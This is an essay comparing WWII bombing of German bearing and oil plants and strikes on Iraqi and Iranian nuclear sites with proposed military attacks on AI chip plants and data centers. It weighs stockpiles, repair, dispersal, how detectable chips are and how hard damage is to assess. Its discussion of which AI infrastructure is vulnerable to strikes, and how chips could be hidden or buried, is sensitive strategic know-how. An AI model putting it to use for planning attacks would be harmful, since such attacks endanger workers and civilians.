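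Smuggling would have to grow enormously to make up for what the export controls block. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese plants, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggled AI chips are harder to dismiss, because they arrive finished and are often better than anything Huawei makes.

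Another objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41 percent. Global Times quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. The newspaper has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that the controls don't work, but there are signs of real progress. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects its next chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

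Market share is a poor measure of how much the controls have helped Chinese producers, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips than it would have without the controls. Huawei already seems to have plenty of customers but too little memory, so a captive market can't increase its output much in the short term. It may help more over a longer period, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find the faults in Huawei's software, and high profits pay for new plants. The controls probably slow China down this decade but leave it with a supply chain that foreigners will be less able to cut off in the next.

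They also depend on secrecy and speed, as a surprise attack would. Chinese companies bought those 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before the American restrictions began, which kept Huawei's production going for about two years. An open threat to bomb chip plants would probably give a rival even longer to stock up.

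## German ball bearings and oil: bombing production in the Second World War

Stockpiles also helped Germany in 1943, when American bombers tried to cripple its arms industry by destroying its ball bearing factories. Almost every tank, aircraft and submarine needed ball bearings, which let wheels and shafts turn with little friction, but the attacks did little harm to arms production. A campaign against oil plants the following year left much of the German air force without fuel, although American planners had ranked oil below bearings as a target.

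### A few plants that every weapon needed

In December 1942, General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, ordered a study of how far bombing could weaken German industry before an invasion of western Europe. The Committee of Operations Analysts, which carried out the study, included a J. P. Morgan banker, a historian, air force officers and officials from wartime intelligence agencies. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, the committee had no specialist in industrial engineering or management.

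For each industry, the committee asked how much Germany produced, the minimum it needed, what stocks and substitutes it had, and how soon a loss would affect the fighting. Damage that took a year to reach the front would not help an army that landed after six months. In March 1943, the committee recommended damaging a few essential industries heavily rather than many slightly. Its list began with aircraft, ball bearings and oil, in that order.

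Bearings looked like an ideal target because plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. The analysts thought that small factories elsewhere could not make the full range, that stockpiling bearings was impractical, and that shortages would begin within a month. The *Plan for the Build-up and Employment of the Bomber Offensive* (1943), by the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in Britain, calculated that destroying a handful of plants would eliminate 76 percent of German bearing production. World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids* quotes a later claim by Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, that he warned Hitler about the danger to Schweinfurt in September 1942.

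The case for striking chip plants is similar, because TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, much as Schweinfurt made half of Germany's ball bearings.

Under the Eighth Air Force's plan, if the first attack on the bearing industry succeeded, the bombers would have to concentrate on the remaining plants immediately. The Eighth Air Force asked for almost 1,200 heavy bombers by the end of September 1943 and warned that three-quarters of that force would achieve less than half the result.

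### The two raids on Schweinfurt

On August 17, 1943, the Eighth Air Force sent 376 bombers into southern Germany. Of these, 230 went to Schweinfurt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*, and the rest attacked an aircraft factory in Regensburg. Allied fighters did not have the range to escort them all the way, and the Germans shot down 60 bombers. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a large official study of the bombing's results, attributes 36 of these losses to the Schweinfurt force. The official history reverses the figures, with 24 lost at Schweinfurt and 36 at Regensburg.

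About 80 high-explosive bombs hit the two main bearing plants. They destroyed or damaged 663 machines at one of the companies, Kugelfischer. Its monthly output of balls fell from 140 tons in July to 69 in August and 50 in September, and did not begin to rise until November. The Survey found that Schweinfurt's total output in September was 35 percent of its earlier level.

The second raid, on October 14, brought heavier losses. Of the 291 bombers sent, 228 reached Schweinfurt and 60 were lost. The Air University History Office's *‘Black Thursday’* adds that 17 of the returning aircraft were fit only for scrap and that 600 crewmen died or became prisoners. The Eighth Air Force had lost 148 bombers in six days. It stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

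The Allies also overestimated the damage they had done. Their analysts estimated that Germany had lost over half of its bearing production capacity, and Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." The October raid had damaged only about 10 percent of the machines, though some were in critical departments. A British ministry reported in November that the plants were ready for another attack, but the Allied planning committee did not make them a high priority for December. Britain's night bombers did not need escorts in the same way, but their commander, Arthur Harris, opposed attacking bottleneck targets of this kind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

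### Why arms production kept rising

After the war, the Survey's investigators examined the bearing industry's records and questioned the officials who had run it. They found no sign that the attacks had any "measurable effect on essential war production", and by the autumn of 1944 bearing output had returned to its pre-raid level. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the Survey's work on overall effects, later called the attacks "sadly useless" in an article in Outlook India.

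Stocks of bearings gave the Germans time. If Kugelfischer made no more balls in October than in September, it had lost about 250 tons by the end of October, or 1.8 months of normal output. Schweinfurt supplied only half of Germany's bearings, so even if every plant in the town suffered as badly, the country lost less than one month's supply. Modest stocks at the factories that used bearings could cover much of that loss, although a total in tons may hide shortages of particular types.

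Engineers also redesigned equipment to use simpler or more plentiful bearings, and buyers looked for finished bearings in Sweden and Switzerland. Direct imports from Sweden made up about 10 percent of Germany's bearing supply during the war, which was too little to replace Schweinfurt but useful for filling gaps.

Meanwhile, the government gave one official almost unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, and began moving production to other places. It could do this because machine tools survived much better than the buildings around them. Willy Messerschmitt, the aircraft manufacturer, said workers at his own plants cleared the rubble off the machines, stretched a tarpaulin over the rafters and resumed production. The four months without an attack let the bearing industry complete much of its move before the bombers returned.

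Aircraft plants recovered in a similar way. In the last week of February 1944, the Allies dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, but the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It reported accepting 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. Germany had entered the war with much unused industrial capacity, and many of its factories still worked only one shift a day.

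But these defensive measures also reduced output. Messerschmitt estimated that dispersal cut Germany's potential aircraft production by as much as 50 percent. The official history concludes that German industry lost about as much output by reorganizing as from the early bombing itself. Air defense took resources too. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reports that a third of the optical industry was making aiming devices for antiaircraft guns and similar equipment. The raids may therefore have slowed the growth of arms production without causing it to fall.

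### Could more raids have been decisive?

Speer said in July 1945, in answer to Allied questions, that destroying the bearing industry would have stopped all arms production within four months, and some important parts of it within two to eight weeks. In the same answers, republished in 2022 as *Other Industries*, he criticized the Allies for spreading their attacks over final assembly and transport, and said that raids had to follow one another fast enough to make rebuilding impossible.

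The Survey described the effects of the raids that took place, while Speer described a campaign that never happened, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. The official history cites the Survey's own opinion that the bearing shortage might have become critical if the Allies had followed up the two attacks of 1943. It also concludes that once the industry had reorganized, further attempts to destroy it could not succeed.

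But the Allies could hardly have carried out Speer's campaign in the autumn of 1943. They lost about a fifth of the bombers they sent on the October raid. At that rate, a force without replacements would shrink by 60 percent in four missions. By early 1944 they had enough long-range escort fighters to attack deep in Germany again, but much of the opportunity had gone.

Speer's estimate of four months is also doubtful. Messerschmitt told his questioners that his company never ran short of bearings, though it was the kind of user that should have suffered first. Speer had a motive to stress how close Germany had come to disaster, because this made the recovery under his ministry look more impressive, and he was known for promoting his achievements with misleading statistics. He also made a similar claim about the chemical industry, which included the synthetic oil plants, saying in the answers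 published by EUCMH that attacks on it alone would have been enough to defeat Germany.

### The oil campaign of 1944

Germany had little crude oil of its own and made much of its fuel from coal. Thirteen large synthetic plants, along with three smaller ones that opened in 1944, produced all of its aviation gasoline. The Committee of Operations Analysts knew that the plants were important but thought that Germany had enough spare refining capacity to reduce the effect of attacks on them. It overestimated the reserves available to the oil industry, its third-choice target, and underestimated those available to the bearing industry, its second choice.

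American bombers first attacked the synthetic plants in force on May 12, 1944, and again on May 28. The main campaign followed the Allied landings in Normandy in June, and by July the bombers had hit every major plant. The Survey gives these monthly figures for production:

| 1944 | All fuel from synthetic plants | Aviation gasoline from synthetic plants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 316,000 tons (average) | 175,000 tons (April) |
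| June | 107,000 tons | No figure |
| July | No figure | 30,000 tons |
| September | 17,000 tons | 5,000 tons |

Output recovered a little in November and December but stayed far below its former level.

Stocks could not cover such a fall for long. Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption* gives Germany's reserve of aviation fuel as 440,000 tons at the end of 1943, less than three months' use at that year's rate. A year later, the reserve was 146,000 tons, even though the air force had cut its consumption by almost a quarter. New pilots received less training, and mechanics ran in new engines for half an hour instead of two. Germany's fighter production peaked in September 1944, the month synthetic fuel output almost stopped, and many of the new aircraft never saw combat.

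The Germans repaired oil plants as energetically as they had repaired bearing plants, with up to 350,000 people at work. At Leuna, the largest synthetic plant, several thousand workers restored some production about ten days after the first attack. After the second, they restarted production in six days and reached 75 percent of capacity in early July. Leuna might have recovered completely if the Allies had then left it alone for four months, as they did Schweinfurt, but they attacked it 22 times in all. Its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack until the end of the war.

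The oil campaign had advantages besides repetition. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* counts 651 attacks on oil targets and 208,566 tons of bombs between May 1944 and May 1945. That is about 17 times the tonnage dropped on the bearing industry in the whole war. The Allies had also gained control of the air by the spring of 1944, so their bombers could attack without losing a fifth of their number. In August, Soviet troops occupied Romania, whose oil fields had been Germany's main source of crude. Attacks on bearings might have worked better under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how much of the oil campaign's success was due to the choice of industry.

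The synthetic oil plants were harder to replace than bearing factories. They were huge and complex, and the Germans had not finished dispersing them or building underground replacements when the war ended. The plants also supplied other industries in ways the planners had missed. Monthly production of synthetic nitrogen, which Germany needed for explosives and fertilizer, fell from 75,000 to 20,000 tons, and factories began filling shells partly with rock salt. Synthetic rubber production fell to about a sixth of its wartime peak.

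Messerschmitt considered the loss of oil the main cause of Germany's defeat. Mierzejewski (2017), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, argues that the economy depended above all on moving coal by rail and water, and collapsed when the Allies cut those routes from late 1944. Both explanations may be right, since the fuel shortage mainly stopped aircraft and tanks, while the coal shortage stopped factories.

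### Fuel, machine tools and AI chips

An AI chip can work for years, so a program's stock would shrink only slowly if production stopped. Germany used up its fuel and fighters much faster. Its aircraft burned fuel on every flight, and the Committee of Operations Analysts estimated that the fighter force equaled only three months of production and that heavy losses forced Germany to replace it every three months. Installed AI chips worldwide equal about 13 months of deliveries at the current rate of growth, and few are lost outside a war.

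Machine tools are a closer match for AI chips than bearings or oil. The committee placed them twelfth on its list because weapons factories could keep working with the tools they had. Germany turned out to have a large reserve of machine tools and never came close to a shortage. Similarly, an AI program that lost its supply of new chips could keep training and running models on the chips it already had.

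However, German factories had more machine tools than they needed, while frontier developers are trying to multiply their computing power every year. The Survey asked whether the production of finished weapons fell. If a program were cut off from new chips, its computing power would barely fall, even as it dropped steadily further behind its plan. An attacker who wants to prevent growth could therefore succeed without the Survey's test showing it.

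Some of what protected Germany's bearing users would also protect AI developers. Chips sold but not yet running would serve as a reserve, and an attacker could easily misjudge its size, as the Allies did with bearings. Designers can also work around a scarce part, as Huawei did with its slower-memory chip. Imports would help China more than the United States, which has no supplier that could replace Taiwan.

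Chipmaking machinery is much more vulnerable to attack than the machine tools of 1943 were. A lathe that survived a roof collapse could run again under a tarpaulin, but a lithography machine needs a clean room, a stable floor and very precise alignment. Fabs are also hard to disperse, so they resemble the synthetic oil plants more than the bearing factories.

Repeated attacks may therefore be less important, but only if the first one does severe damage. The Survey concluded that no indispensable German industry went permanently out of action after a single attack. If each strike on a fab stopped about as much production as the Wuxi fire, an attacker would need around ten of them to keep the plant idle for two years. One strike might be enough if it did so much damage that rebuilding took two years. The Allies could return to Leuna 22 times because they were already fighting a total war against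 Germany. A state that relied on repeated strikes only to delay an AI program would have to keep attacking the same country for years, which would be very hard to present as a limited action and would give its opponents many chances to retaliate.

The attacker would also have to find out how badly it had damaged the plant. Modern weapons are far more accurate than those of 1943, when only about a quarter of American bombs landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point even in a good month. But the Allies learned at Schweinfurt that they could not tell much about the machines inside a building from a photograph of its ruins. An attacker who misjudged the damage might stop too early and see the plant reopen within months, or attack again and kill repair crews at a plant that could not have reopened for years anyway.

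## Iraq 1981 and Iran 2025: bombing nuclear programs to delay them

The Allies bombed German factories as part of a total war. Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had the narrower purpose of delaying a technology the attackers feared. They are therefore closer to the strikes proposed against AI programs, and Yudkowsky cited Osirak as a precedent. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare, so arguments about whether they work rest on a few disputed cases.

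A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to about 90 percent for a weapon. Israel's 1981 strike in Iraq hit a reactor that could have produced plutonium, while the 2025 strikes in Iran mainly targeted enrichment plants.

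### The dispute over Osirak

France sold Iraq the Osirak reactor in the 1970s and had begun to deliver its fuel, highly enriched uranium. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis by Ford, describes how Israel first tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Israel's government said Iraq would have used the reactor that Israel attacked in 1981 to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never built a nuclear bomb, and many people credit the attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney thanked David Ivry, who had commanded the Israeli air force during the attack, for making the war easier. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes a stronger claim, that the attack ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions forever.

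The stronger version is wrong, because inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment program in Iraq after the Gulf War. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli attack prompted this program, drawing on material that became available only after the American invasion of 2003. According to a summary of her evidence in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq had built up some useful nuclear technology by 1981, but nobody had organized the program to make weapons, and political support for doing so was inconsistent. The reactor was also poorly suited to the purpose. After the attack, Iraq began a new, covert weapons program, which was grossly inefficient but close to being able to build a bomb a decade later.

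The best-known figures for the program's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s. He said in 2003 that after the attack the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of what Hamza said, so these numbers are rough at best. But the equipment that inspectors found after 1991 shows that the program had become much larger.

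Without the reactor, Iraq also changed its route to a bomb, turning to uranium enrichment. Its scientists at first used mainly large electromagnets and later also centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. Enrichment was harder and slower than Iraq's leaders had hoped, and by the start of the Gulf War the program still hadn't enriched enough uranium for a weapon.

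However, Israel had destroyed the reactor but not the French fuel, and in 1990 reactor fuel offered Iraq the fastest way to a bomb. After invading Kuwait that August, Iraq started a crash program to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its reactors. The Gulf War interrupted that work.

The secret program was also much harder to attack than the reactor had been. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, reports that planners had listed only two nuclear targets when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991. UN inspectors later found more than 20 sites.

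### Replies in defense of the attack

Defenders of the attack can argue that Iraq would have sought a bomb anyway. Saddam Hussein had strong motives, including a war with Iran that began in 1980, and a country with large oil reserves had little need for this kind of expensive research reactor. If a weapons program was already coming, the attack gained time by forcing Iraq onto a slower route. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower route, and describes its effects as mixed.

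The argument then depends on whether Iraq could have used Osirak to make plutonium without being caught. Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, doubts it. He argues that the reactor was badly equipped to make plutonium and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had tried to do so illegally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, also thought later that its normal checks would have revealed the diversion of fuel. Its inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s and missed the enrichment program, which is a reason to be cautious about that judgment. But Iraq had not declared that program to them, whereas it would have had to misuse Osirak in front of inspectors and French technicians.

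Not all later attacks fit the Iraqi pattern. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and there is no public evidence that Syria built a larger program in response, although it fell into civil war four years later. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) examined attacks on nuclear facilities since 1942 and concluded that some had delayed the target's program without provoking the backlash that critics expect. But the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacking a country with an advanced program may halt the work for a while, then drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

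The delay from the Osirak strike can't be measured, because nobody can observe how far Iraq would have got without the strike. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq was closer to a bomb by 1990 than it would have been if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

### Iran's uranium and its enrichment plants

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22 with attacks on three nuclear sites, and the bombing ended two days later. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) makes it possible to separate fairly clearly the stock (uranium Iran had already enriched) from the flow (what its enrichment plants, and the workshops that made their centrifuges, could add).

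The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. Most of it was enriched to low levels, but 440.9 kilograms were enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, according to a note in the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency calculated the other 8 kilograms from the plants' operating records. By the agency's usual measure, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

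The attacks badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one inside a mountain at Fordow, where it had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the smaller Natanz plant, hit the underground halls of both Natanz plants directly, and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. The attacks also damaged centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan, and the equipment in Isfahan for making the uranium metal that a bomb requires. Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

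The uranium stock was almost certainly damaged less. Much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments still believed most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grew by 32.3 kilograms between May 17 and June 13, 2025. At that pace, the stock of 440.9 kilograms equaled about a year of the production that the strikes interrupted. Similarly, the world's installed AI chips equal about 13 months of deliveries.

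But Iran no longer needed much more production. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes before it reaches 60 percent, so a small fraction of the original centrifuges could finish enriching uranium already at that level. Destroying the plants would greatly delay a large arsenal but delay a first bomb much less. An AI program that lost its fabs would be in a similar position if it already had enough chips to train the model its rivals fear.

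### Why estimates of the delay ran from months to years

President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. Within two weeks, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the CIA, the Pentagon, Israel's Atomic Energy Commission and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, had all given views on the delay to Iran's nuclear program, in public or through press leaks.

| Source | When | Delay | What the estimate described |
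|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, in a leaked early assessment | June 24 | A few months | The program, on the view that its core parts had survived |
| CIA director | June 25 | Years | Rebuilding several destroyed facilities |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | June 25 | Many years | Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons |
| Grossi | Late June | Months | Restarting a small part of Iran's enrichment |
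| Pentagon | July 2 | One to two years | The program as a whole |

Several of these estimates could be true at once. If Iran could set up a few hundred surviving centrifuges in six months but would need five years to rebuild its three plants, Grossi's "months" and the CIA director's "years" would both be right. Published claims about AI are similarly ambiguous when they don't specify whether a delay refers to the next training run or to the whole industry.

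The estimates also rested on different assumptions about the uranium stock. The Israeli commission added that the delay could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. That condition matters more than the number of years, because Iran probably still had the material. The DIA's estimate was lower because the agency believed much of the uranium had escaped the strikes.

Evidence was scarce as well. The DIA made its assessment within days, mainly from images and intercepted communications, and nobody outside Iran could inspect the underground halls. Each government also had political reasons to prefer a particular estimate of the delay. Trump had already announced complete success, so it was embarrassing for him when U.S. intelligence estimated a short delay.

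Seventeen months later, it is still hard to say which estimate was closest. There is no public evidence that Iran has resumed enrichment, which counts against the shortest estimates. But Iran may have chosen not to try while its enemies were watching, and they attacked again after only eight months. The damage, the threat of another attack and Iran's decisions all contributed to the delay, and outsiders can't tell how much each added.

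### What inspectors lost

Before the war, inspectors visited the enrichment plants often. They were last at Fordow three days before the attacks began. The IAEA withdrew its staff from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September allowed some inspections to resume, but only at sites the attacks had missed. Iran cancelled it in November.

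In February 2026, the IAEA could not confirm the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, or that Iran had stopped enrichment. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, but by then it had not done so for more than eight months.

The agency knew even less about Iran's centrifuges. Iran had barred it from the workshops that made them since February 2021, and had removed the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022. This gap in knowledge predated the bombing and made the effect of the bombing harder to judge. If Iran had several thousand spare centrifuges, losing its known plants would delay its program less.

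The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. They also kept inspectors from seeing a fourth, which Iran had told the IAEA about on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still didn't know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

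### The fighting of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damage to the entrance buildings of the larger Natanz plant and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Inspections stopped again, and in June inspectors returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Bushehr was also the only site they visited in the quarter before the agency's November meeting.

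After the second campaign, it was still unclear what had happened to the uranium. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265 to 287 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium may be at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. The group had to rely on images and other indirect evidence. Officials and experts told reporters that the strikes had significantly slowed the program but not eliminated it.

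Iran then made its own uranium harder to reach. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) cites a CNN report that Iranian workers had collapsed tunnels and mined the approaches. American intelligence sources thought this would hinder any plan to remove or destroy the uranium and would let Iran claim that it couldn't reach the uranium either.

The attacks did not produce an agreement either. By July, American intelligence analysts had concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that in November, Trump said no nuclear deal was needed, while Iranian officials rejected proposals to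 send the uranium abroad. Without a deal or a ground operation to take the uranium, the attackers would have to watch the tunnels for as long as they wanted the delay to last.

### Could an attacker find the chips?

Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. It needs no electricity, gives off little heat, and will be as useful in 20 years as it is today. Its exact location is uncertain, even though two of the world's best intelligence services watched Iran closely before and after the attacks, and the IAEA had measured almost all of the material only days or weeks before they began.

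Working AI chips are far easier to find. A campus with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s needs roughly 900 megawatts of power, and its power and cooling equipment is visible from space. An operator could remove the chips, but that would take about 400 truckloads, assuming each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and each truck carries 20 tonnes. The chips would be useless until the owner found another site with enough power, and an attacker who lost track of them could look for new electricity demand.

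Smaller groups of chips are more like the uranium. A few truckloads could fill an ordinary warehouse or factory that already has a strong power supply, where an attacker might not notice them. But a program that scattered its chips across many such sites would have trouble using them for a large training run.

Hidden chips also lose value. With stocks doubling every nine months, a hidden store as large as a program's whole stock today would be only 16 percent of the stock it would otherwise have in two years. A government might still keep some chips for an emergency, but it couldn't store them for a decade, as Iraq did with its French fuel.

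An attacker also needs to find a much larger share of the uranium than of the chips. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, the remaining 44 kilograms would still be enough for a bomb after further enrichment. An AI program that lost 90 percent of the chips it could use would take about eight months to recover in the simple model. A country whose leading program uses only a small part of its chips is more like Iran, because the surviving tenth could keep much of that program running.

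Model weights are the closest equivalent to Iran's uranium, and they are even harder to eliminate because a developer can copy them.

### What burial protected

The IAEA reported heavy damage at Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, even though the Natanz halls are underground and Fordow is under a mountain. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, explained that centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration, so a bomb can ruin them without reaching the hall they stand in. The uranium in the tunnels was much less fragile and probably survived.

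For AI, this suggests that burial would protect a store of chips better than a working data center or a fab. Racks of chips are sturdier than centrifuges, but a data center needs outside power and cooling, and damage to those connections would shut it down even if every chip survived. A fab is more like an enrichment plant because its lithography machines need a very stable floor. Burial could still help a working site by forcing an attacker to use larger, scarcer weapons or by leaving the attacker unsure whether the strike had worked.

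Iran's sealed tunnels protect its uranium, but anyone who wants to use it must first dig it out in view of satellites, which gives an enemy time to attack again. An AI program that sealed its chips underground would likewise protect them for later use but get no computing done in the meantime.

The strikes seem to have made new underground sites more attractive. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a buried complex near Natanz that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Iran began digging there before 2025. On November 26, the Institute for Science and International Security claimed that Iran was building another site inside a mountain at Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi inşa ettiği öne sürüldü*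 says the group traced the start of work to December 2025 and considered the speed unusual. The site's purpose is unknown, and nobody has shown that it is nuclear.

### Would a strike make the target work faster?

Iraq enlarged its program after 1981. Iran's response is less clear. It has restricted inspections and protected its uranium, but there is no public proof that it has decided to build a bomb. Hiding a program can also slow it down. Secrecy made Iraq's program less efficient, because its scientists couldn't openly buy equipment or ask foreign companies for help.

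A leading AI program has less room to speed up than Iraq's nuclear program had in 1981. American AI companies are already pushing hard and spending heavily on computing clusters, and chip plants can't suddenly double their output. But a government could respond to an attack by giving one program chips that would otherwise have gone to retailers, advertisers and social networks.

The effect of such a decision could be large. Suppose that an attack destroys all of a program's chips, and the government then doubles the program's share of new deliveries. Its stock would be

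2S₀(e^(gt) − 1)

after t months. With a nine-month doubling time, the program would return to its old level after 5.3 months instead of nine. After nine months it would have as many chips as if the attack had never happened, and from then on it would have more. Other chip users would bear the loss. This is Braut-Hegghammer's argument about Osirak applied to computing power, and it works only if the government had been holding back before the attack.

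An attack on chip plants leaves less room for this response, because there are no new chips to reassign until the plants restart. The government could still take over existing chips and pay for more plants. If it built twice as many plants as it had lost, the attack might eventually increase its computing power, but only after several years.

Attacks on data centers could push AI programs toward secrecy, which would make them less efficient. Their owners might use smaller sites, disguise their power supplies, publish less research and stop telling investors how many chips they have. Rivals would then know less about how close a program was to a dangerous capability, and anyone planning another attack would have to rely more on guesswork, as attackers did in Iraq in 1991.

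The greatest loss from an attack may be inspectors' access. No country now opens its AI data centers to international inspectors as Iran did its enrichment plants, so an attack today would end little formal access. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would change that, but an attacker could use its list of declared sites to choose targets. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while the threats continued. Any government whose declared data centers had just been bombed would have the same reason to refuse inspections, just when inspectors most needed to see its remaining chips.

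Iran also had no nuclear weapons and retaliated with conventional ones, including the drones that hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The United States and China could respond far more destructively, so an attacker could not count on returning eight months later to hit whatever the first strike had missed.
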